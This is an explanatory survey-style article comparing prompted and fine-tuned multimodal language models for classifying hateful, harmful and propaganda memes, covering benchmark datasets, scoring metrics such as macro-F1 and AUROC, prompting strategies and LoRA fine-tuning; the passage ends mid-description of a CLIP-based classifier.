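# Zero-shot versus fine-tuned multimodal language models for classifying harmful content

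## The task, the datasets and the scores

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Social media platforms receive far more posts than people can inspect, and researchers have been testing whether these models can do part of the sorting, such as separating hateful posts and propaganda from jokes. There are two main ways to get a label from a model. Researchers can describe the category in a prompt and ask whether a post fits it, or they can first train the model on examples that people have already labelled, usually from the same collection as the test examples. Which method works better depends on the category, the model and, to a surprising degree, how the researchers score the results.

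Most of the evidence comes from memes, which in this literature are images with text laid over them. Their meaning usually depends on both the image and the text. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gave what has become the stock example. The words "love the way you smell today" are kind over a picture of roses but insulting over a picture of a skunk, even though neither the words nor the skunk picture is unkind on its own.

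Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset around this difficulty. Whenever their annotators judged a meme hateful, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or wording that would make it harmless, and the altered copy is called a "benign confounder". The skunk meme would have two, one with the same words over roses and one with the same skunk and the words "skunks have a very particular smell". A program that uses only the text must give the original and the roses version the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that uses only the picture must likewise mislabel one of the two skunk memes.

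In the original test set, 40% of the memes are hateful ones for which annotators found both kinds of confounder, and 40% are confounders. Another 10% are hateful through words or picture alone, and the last 10% are ordinary harmless memes. Half the set is hateful, so guessing gets 50% right. Kiela and colleagues found that classifiers using only the image got 52% to 53% right, and one using only the text got 62.8%. Part of the text classifier's lead probably comes from the memes that are hateful in one medium only, since nearly all of those are hateful in their words. The best classifier that combined image and text got 69.5% right, compared with 84.7% for people.

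The design makes the test unlike an ordinary feed. The annotators discarded memes with slurs at the start, because a model could classify those from the text alone, and no real platform receives a carefully made harmless version of every hateful meme. A score on Hateful Memes is therefore a better measure of how well a model combines text and images than of how much hate it would catch in a day's posts.

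### Prompting and fine-tuning

In zero-shot use, the researcher prompts the model with a description of the task and no labelled examples. Few-shot use adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt. Neither changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Models prompted this way are normally instruction-tuned, meaning their makers have trained them to follow written requests in general, but not on the task being tested.

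Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In per-dataset fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model further on the labelled training part of one dataset, then tests it on memes held back from that dataset. Unified fine-tuning trains one model on many datasets and tasks at once. In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) compared three of these four approaches on the same material. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several smaller models zero-shot, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (a small model from Alibaba) for each dataset, and trained a single model on 38 datasets in nine languages.

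Fine-tuned models start with an advantage in this comparison. A model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes has seen 8,500 examples labeled under the same rules as the test set, while a prompted model has only the prompt's description of those rules, which may be one word. A dataset's label convention consists of these rules and the habits annotators form in applying them. The advantage matters mainly because label conventions differ across datasets.

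### What the labels mean

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts. Applying the exceptions requires some knowledge of the world. Ridiculing a celebrity is not hate unless the ridicule is about a protected characteristic. Attacking a terrorist group is not hate either, but equating that group with an ethnicity is.

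Other datasets define hate differently. The labelling instructions in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, add political and social groups to the list of possible targets. They include hate expressed as a joke or sarcasm, and exclude content that is merely offensive. In *MemeCLIP*, Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to separate hate from strong disagreement, but their target categories include individual politicians and organisations such as the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. A vicious meme about Chick-fil-A could therefore be correctly labelled hateful in their dataset and not hateful in Kiela's.

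In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) call a meme harmful if it has the potential to harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society. The harms they list include mental abuse, defamation, emotional disturbance and financial damage. Their category includes all hateful and offensive memes, as well as some that are neither. Their instructions to annotators are narrower than this definition, because they count a meme as harmful only if its maker intended the harm, openly or implicitly. A prompt that copies the definition would therefore set a model a somewhat different task from one that copies the instructions.

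*ArMeme* (Alam, Hasnat and colleagues, 2024) defines propaganda as communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols or entities, and appeals to emotion and prejudice while bypassing rational thought, to move an audience towards a specific goal. The paper acknowledges that memes, as jokes, seldom contain rational discussion anyway. Identifying propaganda in memes therefore depends mainly on recognising the deliberate distortion and the goal, neither of which is directly visible in an image.

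Humour has at least two meanings in these datasets. Shah and colleagues told annotators to mark an image as humorous if its creator meant it to be, whether or not the annotator was amused. In *SemEval-2020 Task 8*, Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers grade each meme from not funny to hilarious, which comes closer to measuring whether people find it funny. Their dataset has a separate scale for sarcasm (saying something other than what one means, usually to mock), while Shah and colleagues count both sarcasm and satire as humour.

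Sarcasm and humour both concern what linguists call pragmatic intent, meaning what the author of a message is trying to do with it, such as mock, persuade or amuse, rather than what it literally says. Intent also helps define categories that seem more clear-cut. Propaganda has to be deliberate, and Shah and colleagues' instructions refer to images that convey hate intentionally.

A meme can fit some of the labels and not others. Pramanick and colleagues reproduce one that compares ABC, CNN and other American news organisations to China, suggesting that they practise heavy censorship. They label it harmful to those organisations, but neither hateful nor offensive. It isn't hateful under Kiela's definition either, since a broadcaster has no race or religion. Under the definition of Alam and colleagues, it is plausibly propaganda if its maker meant to distort. Under Shah's rule, it is humorous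 if the maker meant it as a joke, even if nobody finds it funny. It is sarcastic if the maker was pretending to praise. If the meme instead targeted Chinese people in general, with a dehumanising caption, it would be hateful, but the humour and propaganda labels could easily stay the same.

### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in the comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning.

Hateful Memes is the dataset with the benign confounders. The original version has 10,000 memes, which annotators rebuilt from memes in public American social media groups, replacing each picture with a licensed stock photograph that kept the meaning. Each meme is labelled either hateful or not hateful. A later competition added a second, "unseen" test set, and this one is not balanced. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) count 1,250 non-hateful memes among its 2,000 in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with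 Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*.

HarMeme contains 3,544 real memes about COVID-19, collected mainly through Google's image search. Annotators marked each meme as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. They also labelled the target of each harmful meme as an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) renamed this collection Harm-C and added Harm-P, which contains 3,552 memes about American politics.

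ArMeme contains 5,725 Arabic images from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter. It has four labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not-meme and other. "Other" covers memes with explicit nudity or swearing, memes in another language, and memes that the annotator could not understand.

Sharma and colleagues built the Memotion dataset for SemEval, a series of public contests in language technology. It has 9,871 English-language memes. Five crowd workers graded each one for humour, sarcasm, offence, motivation and overall sentiment. The labels overlap heavily. Annotators found about 76% of the memes at least somewhat funny, 79% at least somewhat sarcastic, and 63% both.

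The MET-Meme dataset focuses on figurative meaning and contains 10,045 text-image pairs. People labelled each pair for whether it contains a metaphor, what sentiment it expresses, what its author intended and how offensive it is (*MET-Meme*, 2022).

MAMI, a dataset from a 2022 SemEval contest, covers only misogyny and its subtypes, whereas Hateful Memes covers hate based on many protected characteristics, including sex.

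Shah and colleagues introduced PrideMM, a dataset of 5,063 images from 2020 to 2024 about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Some are posters and infographics, which are not strictly memes. Annotators labelled each image for hate, stance towards the movement and humour, and identified the target of each hateful image. About half the images are labelled hateful, and about 68% are labelled humorous.

Age has not retired these collections. *MemeTAG* (2026), which proposes a new classifier, still uses Hateful Memes, HarMeme and PrideMM as its tests.

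### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It is simple to understand, but it is easy to inflate when most examples belong to one class. The ArMeme test set has 1,134 images: 746 are not propaganda, 275 are propaganda, 57 are not memes and 56 are "other". A program that always answers "not propaganda" has an accuracy of 65.8%.

The F1 score exposes this. It combines two quantities for a given class. Precision is the share of the program's "propaganda" answers, say, that are correct. Recall is the share of the actual propaganda that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

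F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. For the program that always answers "not propaganda", precision on that class is 0.658 and recall is 1, because it misses none. Its F1 on that class is 2 × 0.658 / 1.658, or 0.794. It never finds a member of the other three classes, so it scores 0 on each. The average of the four scores is 0.198. Alam and colleagues include this program as a baseline and report the same two figures.

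If a test has K classes and the most common one makes up a share p of the examples, a classifier that always predicts that class has an accuracy of p and a macro-F1 of 2p / (K(1 + p)).

| Test set | Constant answer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArMeme, four labels | not propaganda | 65.8% | 0.198 |
| Hateful Memes, original test | not hateful | 50.0% | 0.333 |
| Hateful Memes, unseen test | not hateful | 62.5% | 0.385 |
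| HarMeme, two labels | harmless | 64.8% | 0.393 |
| HarMeme, three labels | harmless | 64.8% | 0.262 |

The two rows for Hateful Memes show why it matters which test set a study used. The text-only classifier's accuracy of 62.8% on the original test reflects some learning, but a program that has learned nothing can score almost the same on the unseen test. The HarMeme rows come from Pramanick and colleagues, who scored the task once with all three levels of harm and once with the two harmful levels merged. The constant answer is right equally often both times, but its macro-F1 is a third lower with three classes because there is one more class to miss. Shahroor and colleagues likewise reduced most of their 38 datasets to yes-or-no questions, so their macro-F1 scores are not directly comparable with those of studies that kept the original labels.

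Because macro-F1 weights every class equally, the not-meme and "other" classes in ArMeme together make up a tenth of the test images but half of the score. A model can classify propaganda quite well and still get a poor macro-F1 because it applies the "other" label differently from the annotators. Some studies therefore also report weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by the class's size. Like accuracy, this measure depends mostly on the large classes, and the constant program scores 0.522 on ArMeme.

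The ranking of models can depend on whether they are scored by accuracy or macro-F1. On the three-level version of HarMeme, Pramanick and colleagues found that the classifier ViLBERT had higher accuracy than Visual BERT (75.7% to 74.0%) but a lower macro-F1 (48.8 to 53.9, on a scale of 100). They considered macro-F1 the more relevant measure because the classes are so unequal in size.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that a model gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one. It needs a score for each meme, say from 0 to 1, for how likely the meme is to be hateful. Suppose a model gives two hateful memes 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible hateful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a meme is classed as hateful. With a cut-off of 0.5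 the model gets two of the four memes right, and with 0.3 it gets three, but the AUROC is 0.75 either way. A program that gives every meme the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever share of the test set is hateful.

Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for Hateful Memes, with accuracy alongside because it is easier to interpret. AUROC requires a score by which to rank the memes, and a prompted model that writes only "hateful" or "not hateful" doesn't give one. Unless researchers can recover the probabilities behind those words, they can compare such models only on accuracy and F1.

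## How a prompted model arrives at a label

A prompted model produces a label the way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It has no part specifically for detecting hate, so researchers have to set up the task in the prompt and then find the label in the reply.

### From image to label

An image encoder, a separate neural network, cuts the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connector then converts these lists into visual tokens, in the same format the language model uses for words, and the model receives them alongside the tokens of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the connector is a small network that processes only the picture. In InstructBLIP, from the same year, the connector also processes the text of the instruction, so the instruction can affect what information about the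 picture reaches the language model.

*Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) tested both of these models with eight versions of a prompt, and its templates are typical. The shortest names two permitted labels, asks for one of them and nothing else, and shows what each answer should look like. Longer versions add the words printed on the meme, which a text-recognition program has already extracted, and a definition of each label from the dataset's paper. Some also ask for an explanation of up to 30 words. The prompt in *PEST* (2026) has all of this plus a caption describing the picture, and asks for a short "intervention" to accompany any meme the model labels hateful.

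The model then generates its reply, and a small program called a parser extracts the label. *Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) looks for an exact match with one of the permitted labels. *PrismAgent* (Ding, Yang and Zhang, 2026) has the model write its analysis after "Thought" and its verdict after "Answer", which makes the verdict easy to find.

Labels can vary between runs, because the software may sample from the likely next tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Ding and colleagues set it to zero for every judgement, so that repeating the experiment gives the same labels. Rizwan and colleagues got worse results at low temperatures and used 0.8 or 1.0, so some of their memes might get a different label on a second run.

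### Where the boundary comes from

Without labelled examples to learn from, the boundary between hateful and harmless is wherever the model finds the two labels equally probable. Suppose that after a certain meme and prompt, a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.30 and "harmless" 0.45, with the other 0.25 spread over different ways of starting a reply. A researcher with access to these probabilities can turn them into a continuous score:

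score = P(hateful) / (P(hateful) + P(harmless))

The score here is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40, so the answer is "harmless". If a label takes several tokens, one multiplies their probabilities first. If a new wording of the prompt raises the odds of "hateful" against "harmless" by 80% for every meme, the odds for this one go from 2:3 to 6:5, its score rises to 0.55, and its label changes to "hateful". The ranking of the memes stays the same, and so does AUROC, but accuracy may change a lot.

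Much of the boundary between harmful and harmless content comes from the model's general training. The model has learned from text how people use words like "hateful", and its makers have usually trained it further to be safe and polite. According to Pan and colleagues, this further training makes models tend to read memes as light-hearted jokes and to describe people neutrally, as "a person", leaving out the race or disability that a hateful meme may be about. The two small multimodal models in their study labelled too many memes harmless on most datasets. The wording of the prompt also shifts the boundary, and the order in which it lists the labels can too, since language models often favour an option because of its position.

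Even the answer format can change the label. Ouyang, Jaidka and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Meme Detection through Context-Sensitive Prompting and Fine-Grained Labeling*, tested InternVL2-8B, a small open model, on the Hateful Memes dataset. With a plain question, the model detected 40% of the hateful memes when it had to answer yes or no, and 65% when it had to answer on a scale. Accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.1%, because the share of harmless memes wrongly flagged also rose, from about 18% to 41% (calculated from the paper's figures). The scale made the model more likely to label memes hateful, but hardly any better at distinguishing hateful memes from harmless ones. When the prompt defined the categories of hate in detail, the answer format made almost no difference (47% and 48% detected).

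Ouyang and colleagues also report AUROC, but their figures for the prompted model do not separate these two effects as AUROC should. The figures exactly equal the average of the model's success rates on hateful and harmless memes. AUROC takes that value when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers alone, so it still depends on the cut-off. The AUROC figures in Rizwan and colleagues follow the same pattern and match accuracy in almost every case on the balanced datasets.

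### Bare questions and definitions

The wording of a prompt can matter a surprising amount. Rizwan and colleagues tested their eight prompts with five open models on Hateful Memes, MAMI, HarMeme and Harm-P. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had an average macro-F1 of 0.555 with the bare question. Adding definitions and the extracted text raised this to 0.620, but then asking for an explanation as well lowered it to 0.496. With the 7-billion-parameter version, asking for an explanation raised the average from 0.568 to 0.605.

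Adding a definition to the prompt could also lower a model's score. IDEFICS, another open model of that generation, had a macro-F1 of 0.488 on Hateful Memes with the bare question and 0.334 when the prompt defined hate, which is almost exactly what a model would score by giving every meme the same label. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 matched that constant-answer baseline with the bare question on both Hateful Memes and HarMeme.

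Some models gave no usable label. InstructBLIP often evaded the question or ignored the requested format. Rizwan and colleagues left 12 of the 40 combinations of model and prompt out of their overall ranking because the model failed to give a permitted label for at least 90% of the memes. A researcher can count a refusal as an error, count it as "harmless" or drop the meme from the test, and the choice changes the result. Dropping the meme inflates the model's score if the model mostly refuses difficult or offensive memes.

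These are 2023 models, and newer ones follow formatting instructions much better. But newer models can still give almost every input the same label, as happened in a more recent experiment with chain-of-thought.

### Reasoning before the label

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives the label, so it predicts the label from text that includes that reasoning. Kmainasi and colleagues ran nine models with and without chain-of-thought on the unseen Hateful Memes test set and on ArMeme. For the runs without it, they switched off any built-in thinking mode.

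Mean macro-F1 rose by 0.022 on Hateful Memes and by 0.079 on ArMeme, and seven of the nine models improved on each dataset. The main effect on Hateful Memes was that models missed fewer hateful memes, though they sometimes also raised more false alarms. For instance, Llama-3.2-11B's macro-F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.592 while its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 60.0%.

The larger gain on ArMeme should be interpreted with some caution because the starting scores were so low. Without chain-of-thought, the nine models averaged 0.218, barely above the 0.198 for always answering "not propaganda", and four of them scored below that. Llama-3.2-11B labelled about 95% of the images "not-meme", a category that covers only 5% of the test set, and its accuracy was 7.0%. With chain-of-thought, its accuracy rose to 35.3%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 67.5%, and its macro-F1 from 0.155 to 0.345.

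Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential on a task so unlike most of what the models were trained on. But much of the improvement may come from models no longer defaulting to a bad answer. Even with chain-of-thought, no model beat the 65.8% accuracy of always giving the same answer by more than three points. The two models that had done best without chain-of-thought got worse with it. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.350 to 0.290 and Llama-4-Scout from 0.340 to 0.284, although the researchers describe GPT-4.1 as the only exception in their discussion.

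Chain-of-thought also changed the explanations that the models gave with their labels. Kmainasi and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare these explanations with references that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. With chain-of-thought, the average score fell by 5.9 points out of 100 on Hateful Memes and 2.7 on ArMeme. The score can fall even when the argument is sound, because the references are short and written in one style, and a model that has just reasoned at length may write differently.

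Continuous scores are also harder to get when a model reasons before it answers. Once it has written several sentences arguing that a meme is hateful, the probability of the label "hateful" is usually close to 1, whatever it was before the reasoning. Researchers can run the model several times and use the share of runs that end in "hateful" as the score, but that takes several times as much computation.

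### Turning the meme into text

Pan and colleagues separate describing a meme from judging it. A multimodal model with 7 billion parameters first describes the meme. If the meme shows people, the system asks one question at a time about their race, gender, disability and appearance, and whether any of them is a celebrity, because a general description tends to leave these details out. A text-only model combines the answers into a single description, then judges the meme from that description by reasoning step by step through written guidelines.

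The guidelines instruct the model to identify the target first, look for implied meanings, and not assume that the tone is playful. They also list common patterns, such as stereotypes about women and housework, and exceptions that count as harmless. In one example, a meme links a Middle Eastern person with a plane. The model interpreted this as a remark about owning a plane, and so about wealth, when it had no guidelines, but recognised an allusion to the September 11 attacks when it had them.

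Most of the benefit on HarMeme came from the guidelines. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the text-only models, reading the same kind of description with and without them:

| Dataset | No guidelines | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| HarMeme | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| Harm-P | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| MAMI | 76.4% | 79.9% |
| PrideMM | 66.5% | 71.6% |

Converting the image to text had mixed effects on its own. Qwen2.5-7B, given descriptions without guidelines, scored 66.7% on Hateful Memes, against 64.2% for the similarly sized Qwen2-VL-7B given the memes directly. On HarMeme it scored lower, at 59.9% against 67.5%. A description can also omit a crucial detail. For one meme, the small model describing the images failed to recognise Anne Frank, so the text-only model lacked the context to interpret the word "ash". Still, replacing the small model's descriptions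 with ones from GPT-4o-mini gave no consistent improvement, so weak image recognition was probably not the main limit.

The way Pan and colleagues wrote their guidelines helps explain the 24-point gain on HarMeme. They studied the datasets' definitions, annotation instructions and representative memes, wrote down the criteria they found, and refined the text by trying it on sample memes. Some of the exceptions in the guidelines reflect the biases of a dataset's annotators. The method still counts as zero-shot, but it is quite different from asking the model a bare question, because a person has learned something about the label convention and passed it on in words.

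The exact wording of the guidelines mattered less than it did for the older models. When Pan and colleagues rephrased, shuffled or modified them, Qwen2.5-14B still gained an average of 22 points on HarMeme and kept 1.8 points of its 2.4-point gain on Hateful Memes. Guidance that GPT-4o had written for an earlier system worked less well. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on HarMeme by under 8 points and lowered Mistral-12B's score on MAMI by 5.5 points.

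With guidelines, these models beat some trained classifiers. On Hateful Memes, Mistral-12B got 72.9%, ahead of the 71.5% of IntMeme, which combines two older encoders, FLAVA and RoBERTa, but behind the 75.1% of Pro-Cap, a trained system from 2023. On MAMI, Qwen2.5-14B got 79.9%, more than six points above both trained systems. LMM-RGCL, which fine-tunes the 2024 multimodal model Qwen2-VL-7B, is a stronger baseline. It got 82.1% on Hateful Memes and 88.1% on HarMeme, well ahead of the prompted models, but only tied with Qwen2.5-14B on MAMI.

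### Labelled examples in the prompt

Pan and colleagues tested whether a few labelled examples show a model how a dataset is labelled better than rules do. They replaced the guidelines with 4, 6, 8 or 10 randomly chosen examples, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the examples lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes by 0.7 points for both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B. On HarMeme they raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Qwen and 1.2 points for Mistral, far less than the guidelines did. Mistral's macro-F1 on HarMeme fell by nearly 5 points.

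This isn't a very strong test of few-shot prompting, because the examples were text descriptions rather than actual memes, and a random meme about vaccines may not help a model much in classifying one that mocks a politician. *AHA-Memes* chooses its examples more carefully. It ranks the labelled memes by how similar their text is to the new meme's, ranks them again by image similarity, and combines the two rankings. But even with good examples, the model has to infer the definition of harm used to label them, and ten memes can fit many definitions.

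### Several calls for each meme

Other systems use unlabelled memes for context and split the judgement among several calls to the same model. *MIND* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first retrieves the three most similar memes from the dataset's training part, ignoring their labels. The model goes through them one by one and builds up a list of insights about what might make such memes harmful. It then builds a second list in reverse order, so that the last meme is also read first. Two separate calls to the model, called "debaters", each use one list to judge the new meme. If they disagree, a third call decides.

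PrismAgent has a similar structure with more steps. Two calls rewrite the meme's text, one as a kind person might have put it and the other as a malicious person might. The system retrieves similar unlabelled memes for the original and both rewrites, and builds a set of general rules from each group. The model judges the original meme three times, once with each set of rules, and a final call settles any disagreement.

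Both systems gave large gains over a single chain-of-thought call to LLaVA-1.5-13B. Ding and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of spending extra computation. In self-consistency, the model answers several times and the majority wins. In iterative refinement, it revises its own answer. The accuracies were as follows:

| Method | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 62.3% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
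| Self-consistency | 66.4% | 62.2% | 70.1% |
| Iterative refinement | 67.2% | 61.0% | 67.1% |
| MIND | 68.9% | 60.8% | 68.9% |
| PrismAgent | 70.6% | 64.0% | 70.7% |

PrismAgent comes first in every column, and Ding and colleagues take these results as evidence that the gain comes from dividing the task into roles. But on Hateful Memes and MAMI, asking the same question several times and taking a vote achieves most of the gain over a single call. PrismAgent adds 1.8 points to that on Hateful Memes and 0.6 on MAMI. The roles account for a larger share on HarMeme, about half of the improvement.

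PrismAgent's accuracy also depends on the set-up. With two retrieved memes instead of three at the rule-building step, it scored 55.2% on Hateful Memes, the same as a single call. When it retrieved memes from HarMeme instead of the Hateful Memes training data, it scored 58.6%. So although PrismAgent needs no labels, it needs a supply of memes similar to the ones it classifies.

Better base models leave less room for improvement. Liu and colleagues found that MIND raised accuracy on Hateful Memes by 5.6 points with LLaVA-1.5-13B, but by only 2.4 with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy is the safer figure here because their macro-F1 for the larger model is higher than its accuracy, which is impossible on a balanced test set. The smallest model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because it was too weak to produce useful insights. A single call to GPT-4o beat the 34-billion-parameter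 version of PrismAgent on Hateful Memes and MAMI, but not on HarMeme. PrismAgent also took 33 seconds per meme in one test, compared with 5 for a single call, and *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports that even prompting GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 directly uses many tokens.

PrismAgent was compared with only two trained models, Late Fusion and MOMENTA, both from 2021, which weakens the comparison. Its 34-billion-parameter version beat both on Hateful Memes and MAMI but lost to both on HarMeme. On Hateful Memes it scored 66.8%, against 61.3% for MOMENTA, but Kiela and colleagues' best classifier had already scored 69.5% in 2020 on a different but equally balanced set of memes from the same collection.

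In *SyRHM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran MIND with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a baseline for their own system. SyRHM also retrieves similar memes, then translates the descriptions into logical statements and reasons from both. On Hateful Memes, a single call got 63.2%, MIND got 63.8% and SyRHM got 66.1%, so MIND had lost nearly all of its advantage over a single call.

On HarMeme, MIND's accuracy with the newer model was 41.5%, down from 67.2% for the single call. The debate had mostly switched the model's default answer from harmless to harmful, according to counts reconstructed from the other measures Wang and colleagues report. Of the 354 test memes, 124 were harmful. The single call labelled only 16 memes harmful, and was right about 12 of them. MIND labelled 325 harmful, including 121 of the harmful memes but also 204 of the 230 harmless ones.

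## How a fine-tuned model arrives at a label

In a prompted model, the boundary between harmful and harmless content depends on the model's general training and the wording of the prompt. Fine-tuning moves that boundary towards the one the annotators used. The researcher runs labelled memes through the model and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. A training algorithm then makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss, usually over several passes through the training data.

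### Writing the label or scoring it

In generative training, the model learns to write the correct label as text. When the label is a single token, the loss for one meme is

loss = −log P(correct label)

where P is the probability that the model gives to that token after the meme and the prompt. Take the earlier example of a model that gave "hateful" a probability of 0.30, "harmless" 0.45, and other ways of starting a reply 0.25. If the annotators labelled the meme hateful, the loss is 1.20, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability of "hateful" to 0.90 would lower the loss to 0.11. Some of that extra probability has to come from the other ways of starting a reply, so the model learns the answer format along with the label convention. If the target is longer than one token, the loss is the sum over all its tokens.

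The alternative is a classification head, a small output layer that replaces the written answer. It takes the language model's internal representation of the last token, a list h of several thousand numbers, and turns it into a probability p that the meme is hateful:

z = w·h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of trainable weights, one for each number in h, and b is one more. The loss is called cross-entropy:

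loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a hateful meme and 0 for a harmless one, so one of the two terms is always zero, which again leaves minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. With more than two labels, the head computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The two losses differ mainly in the outputs they allow. A generative model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, while a classification head can return only the permitted labels. A head therefore never refuses, needs no parser, and gives the continuous score that AUROC requires. But it can't explain its answer, and it fits only one set of labels, so Shahroor and colleagues had to train a separate head for each dataset. A generative model can write the labels of any dataset as words. Researchers can also get scores from it by comparing the probabilities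 of the permitted labels, as *Small Cues, Big Consequences* did for its fine-tuned multimodal models.

A model can also learn both ways at once. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with LMM-RGCL, the trained system that beat the guided prompts on Hateful Memes and HarMeme. In the first stage, the same internal representation feeds both the layer that generates words and a small classifier, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The second stage trains only the classifier, using similar memes as comparisons.

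Neither adding a classification head nor training the model to write the label seems to give a large advantage. Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a classification head and got a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the unseen Hateful Memes test set. The "Thinking" version of the model, trained to write labels and explanations, got 0.75, or 0.77 when the training data also named the type of attack and the group attacked. The comparison is imperfect because the base models and the training data both differ.

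### Training a small part of the weights

A model with 8 billion parameters is expensive to retrain in full, and every dataset would need its own complete copy. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

output = Wx + BAx

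Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so training changes 131,072 weights instead of 16,777,216, about 0.8% as many.

The matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 outputs, so the update can respond to only 16 combinations of the input. This may be enough to learn a label convention, since the model can already process the caption and has some ability to recognize insults. *LoRA* found that the method matched or beat full fine-tuning on four text-only language models, and on GPT-3 it cut trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

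*BaLoRA* (2026) describes B as normally starting at zero and A at small random values. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, developers can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

Shahroor and colleagues used rank 16 throughout the language model. In *PhantomTroupe@CASE 2025*, Amin, Horaira and colleagues (2025) used rank 128, which would train 6.25% of the weights in the example layer. Kmainasi and colleagues updated the language model's own weights on four H200 processors.

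### What stays frozen

Most of these researchers left the vision encoder unchanged. Shahroor and colleagues also froze the connector that converts its output into visual tokens. Freezing these parts saves memory and keeps training on only a few thousand memes from damaging the model's general visual knowledge.

A frozen image encoder converts each picture into the same numbers before and after training. The language model can learn to give more weight to a gesture or a flag that the encoder already represents. But if the encoder gives almost the same output for an extremist symbol and a harmless logo, no number of labelled examples will teach the language model to tell them apart by sight. It can only learn to guess from the caption and the rest of the scene.

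Amin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write 0 or 1, using LoRA on both the vision encoder and the language part, for a contest whose data came mainly from PrideMM. The model classified 80.9% of 507 test memes correctly. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports 75.1% on PrideMM for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL whose vision components stayed frozen.

This gap may not come from adapting the encoder, because the text-only classifiers show one of about the same size. DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, got 74.2% in the contest, while BERT itself got 67.9% on PrideMM in the other paper. The contest data or the training set-up may have been more favourable. Amin and colleagues didn't run their model with a frozen encoder, which would have shown whether adapting it made the difference.

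### A small classifier on frozen features

Much smaller classifiers can work without a language model that generates text. Many use CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. One encodes images and the other text, and OpenAI trained them to produce similar lists of numbers for matching images and captions. Researchers freeze both encoders and train only a classifier on their output.

MemePIVOT, which *Small Cues, Big Consequences* proposed, is a fairly elaborate example. Frozen CLIP encoders produce one list of numbers for the whole image, one for each image patch, one for the whole text and one for each word. The rest of the system has three parts.

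The local branch matches words to patches. It first discards patches that consist mostly of printed text, then assigns every word-patch pair a distance, which is low when CLIP rates the two as similar. Unbalanced optimal transport then searches for the matching with the smallest total distance. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, but the unbalanced version has "dustbins" for words and patches without a good match. In the skunk meme, "smell" might match the patches showing the skunk, while "the" and a patch of grass could go unmatched.

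For each word, the branch records the word itself, a weighted average of its matching patches, the difference between the two, and how much of the word went unmatched. It makes a similar record for each patch and keeps only the patches with the strongest matches. A small neural network combines these records into a single representation.

The global branch uses only the lists for the whole image and the whole text. It keeps the general scene and tone, which word-by-word matching can lose.

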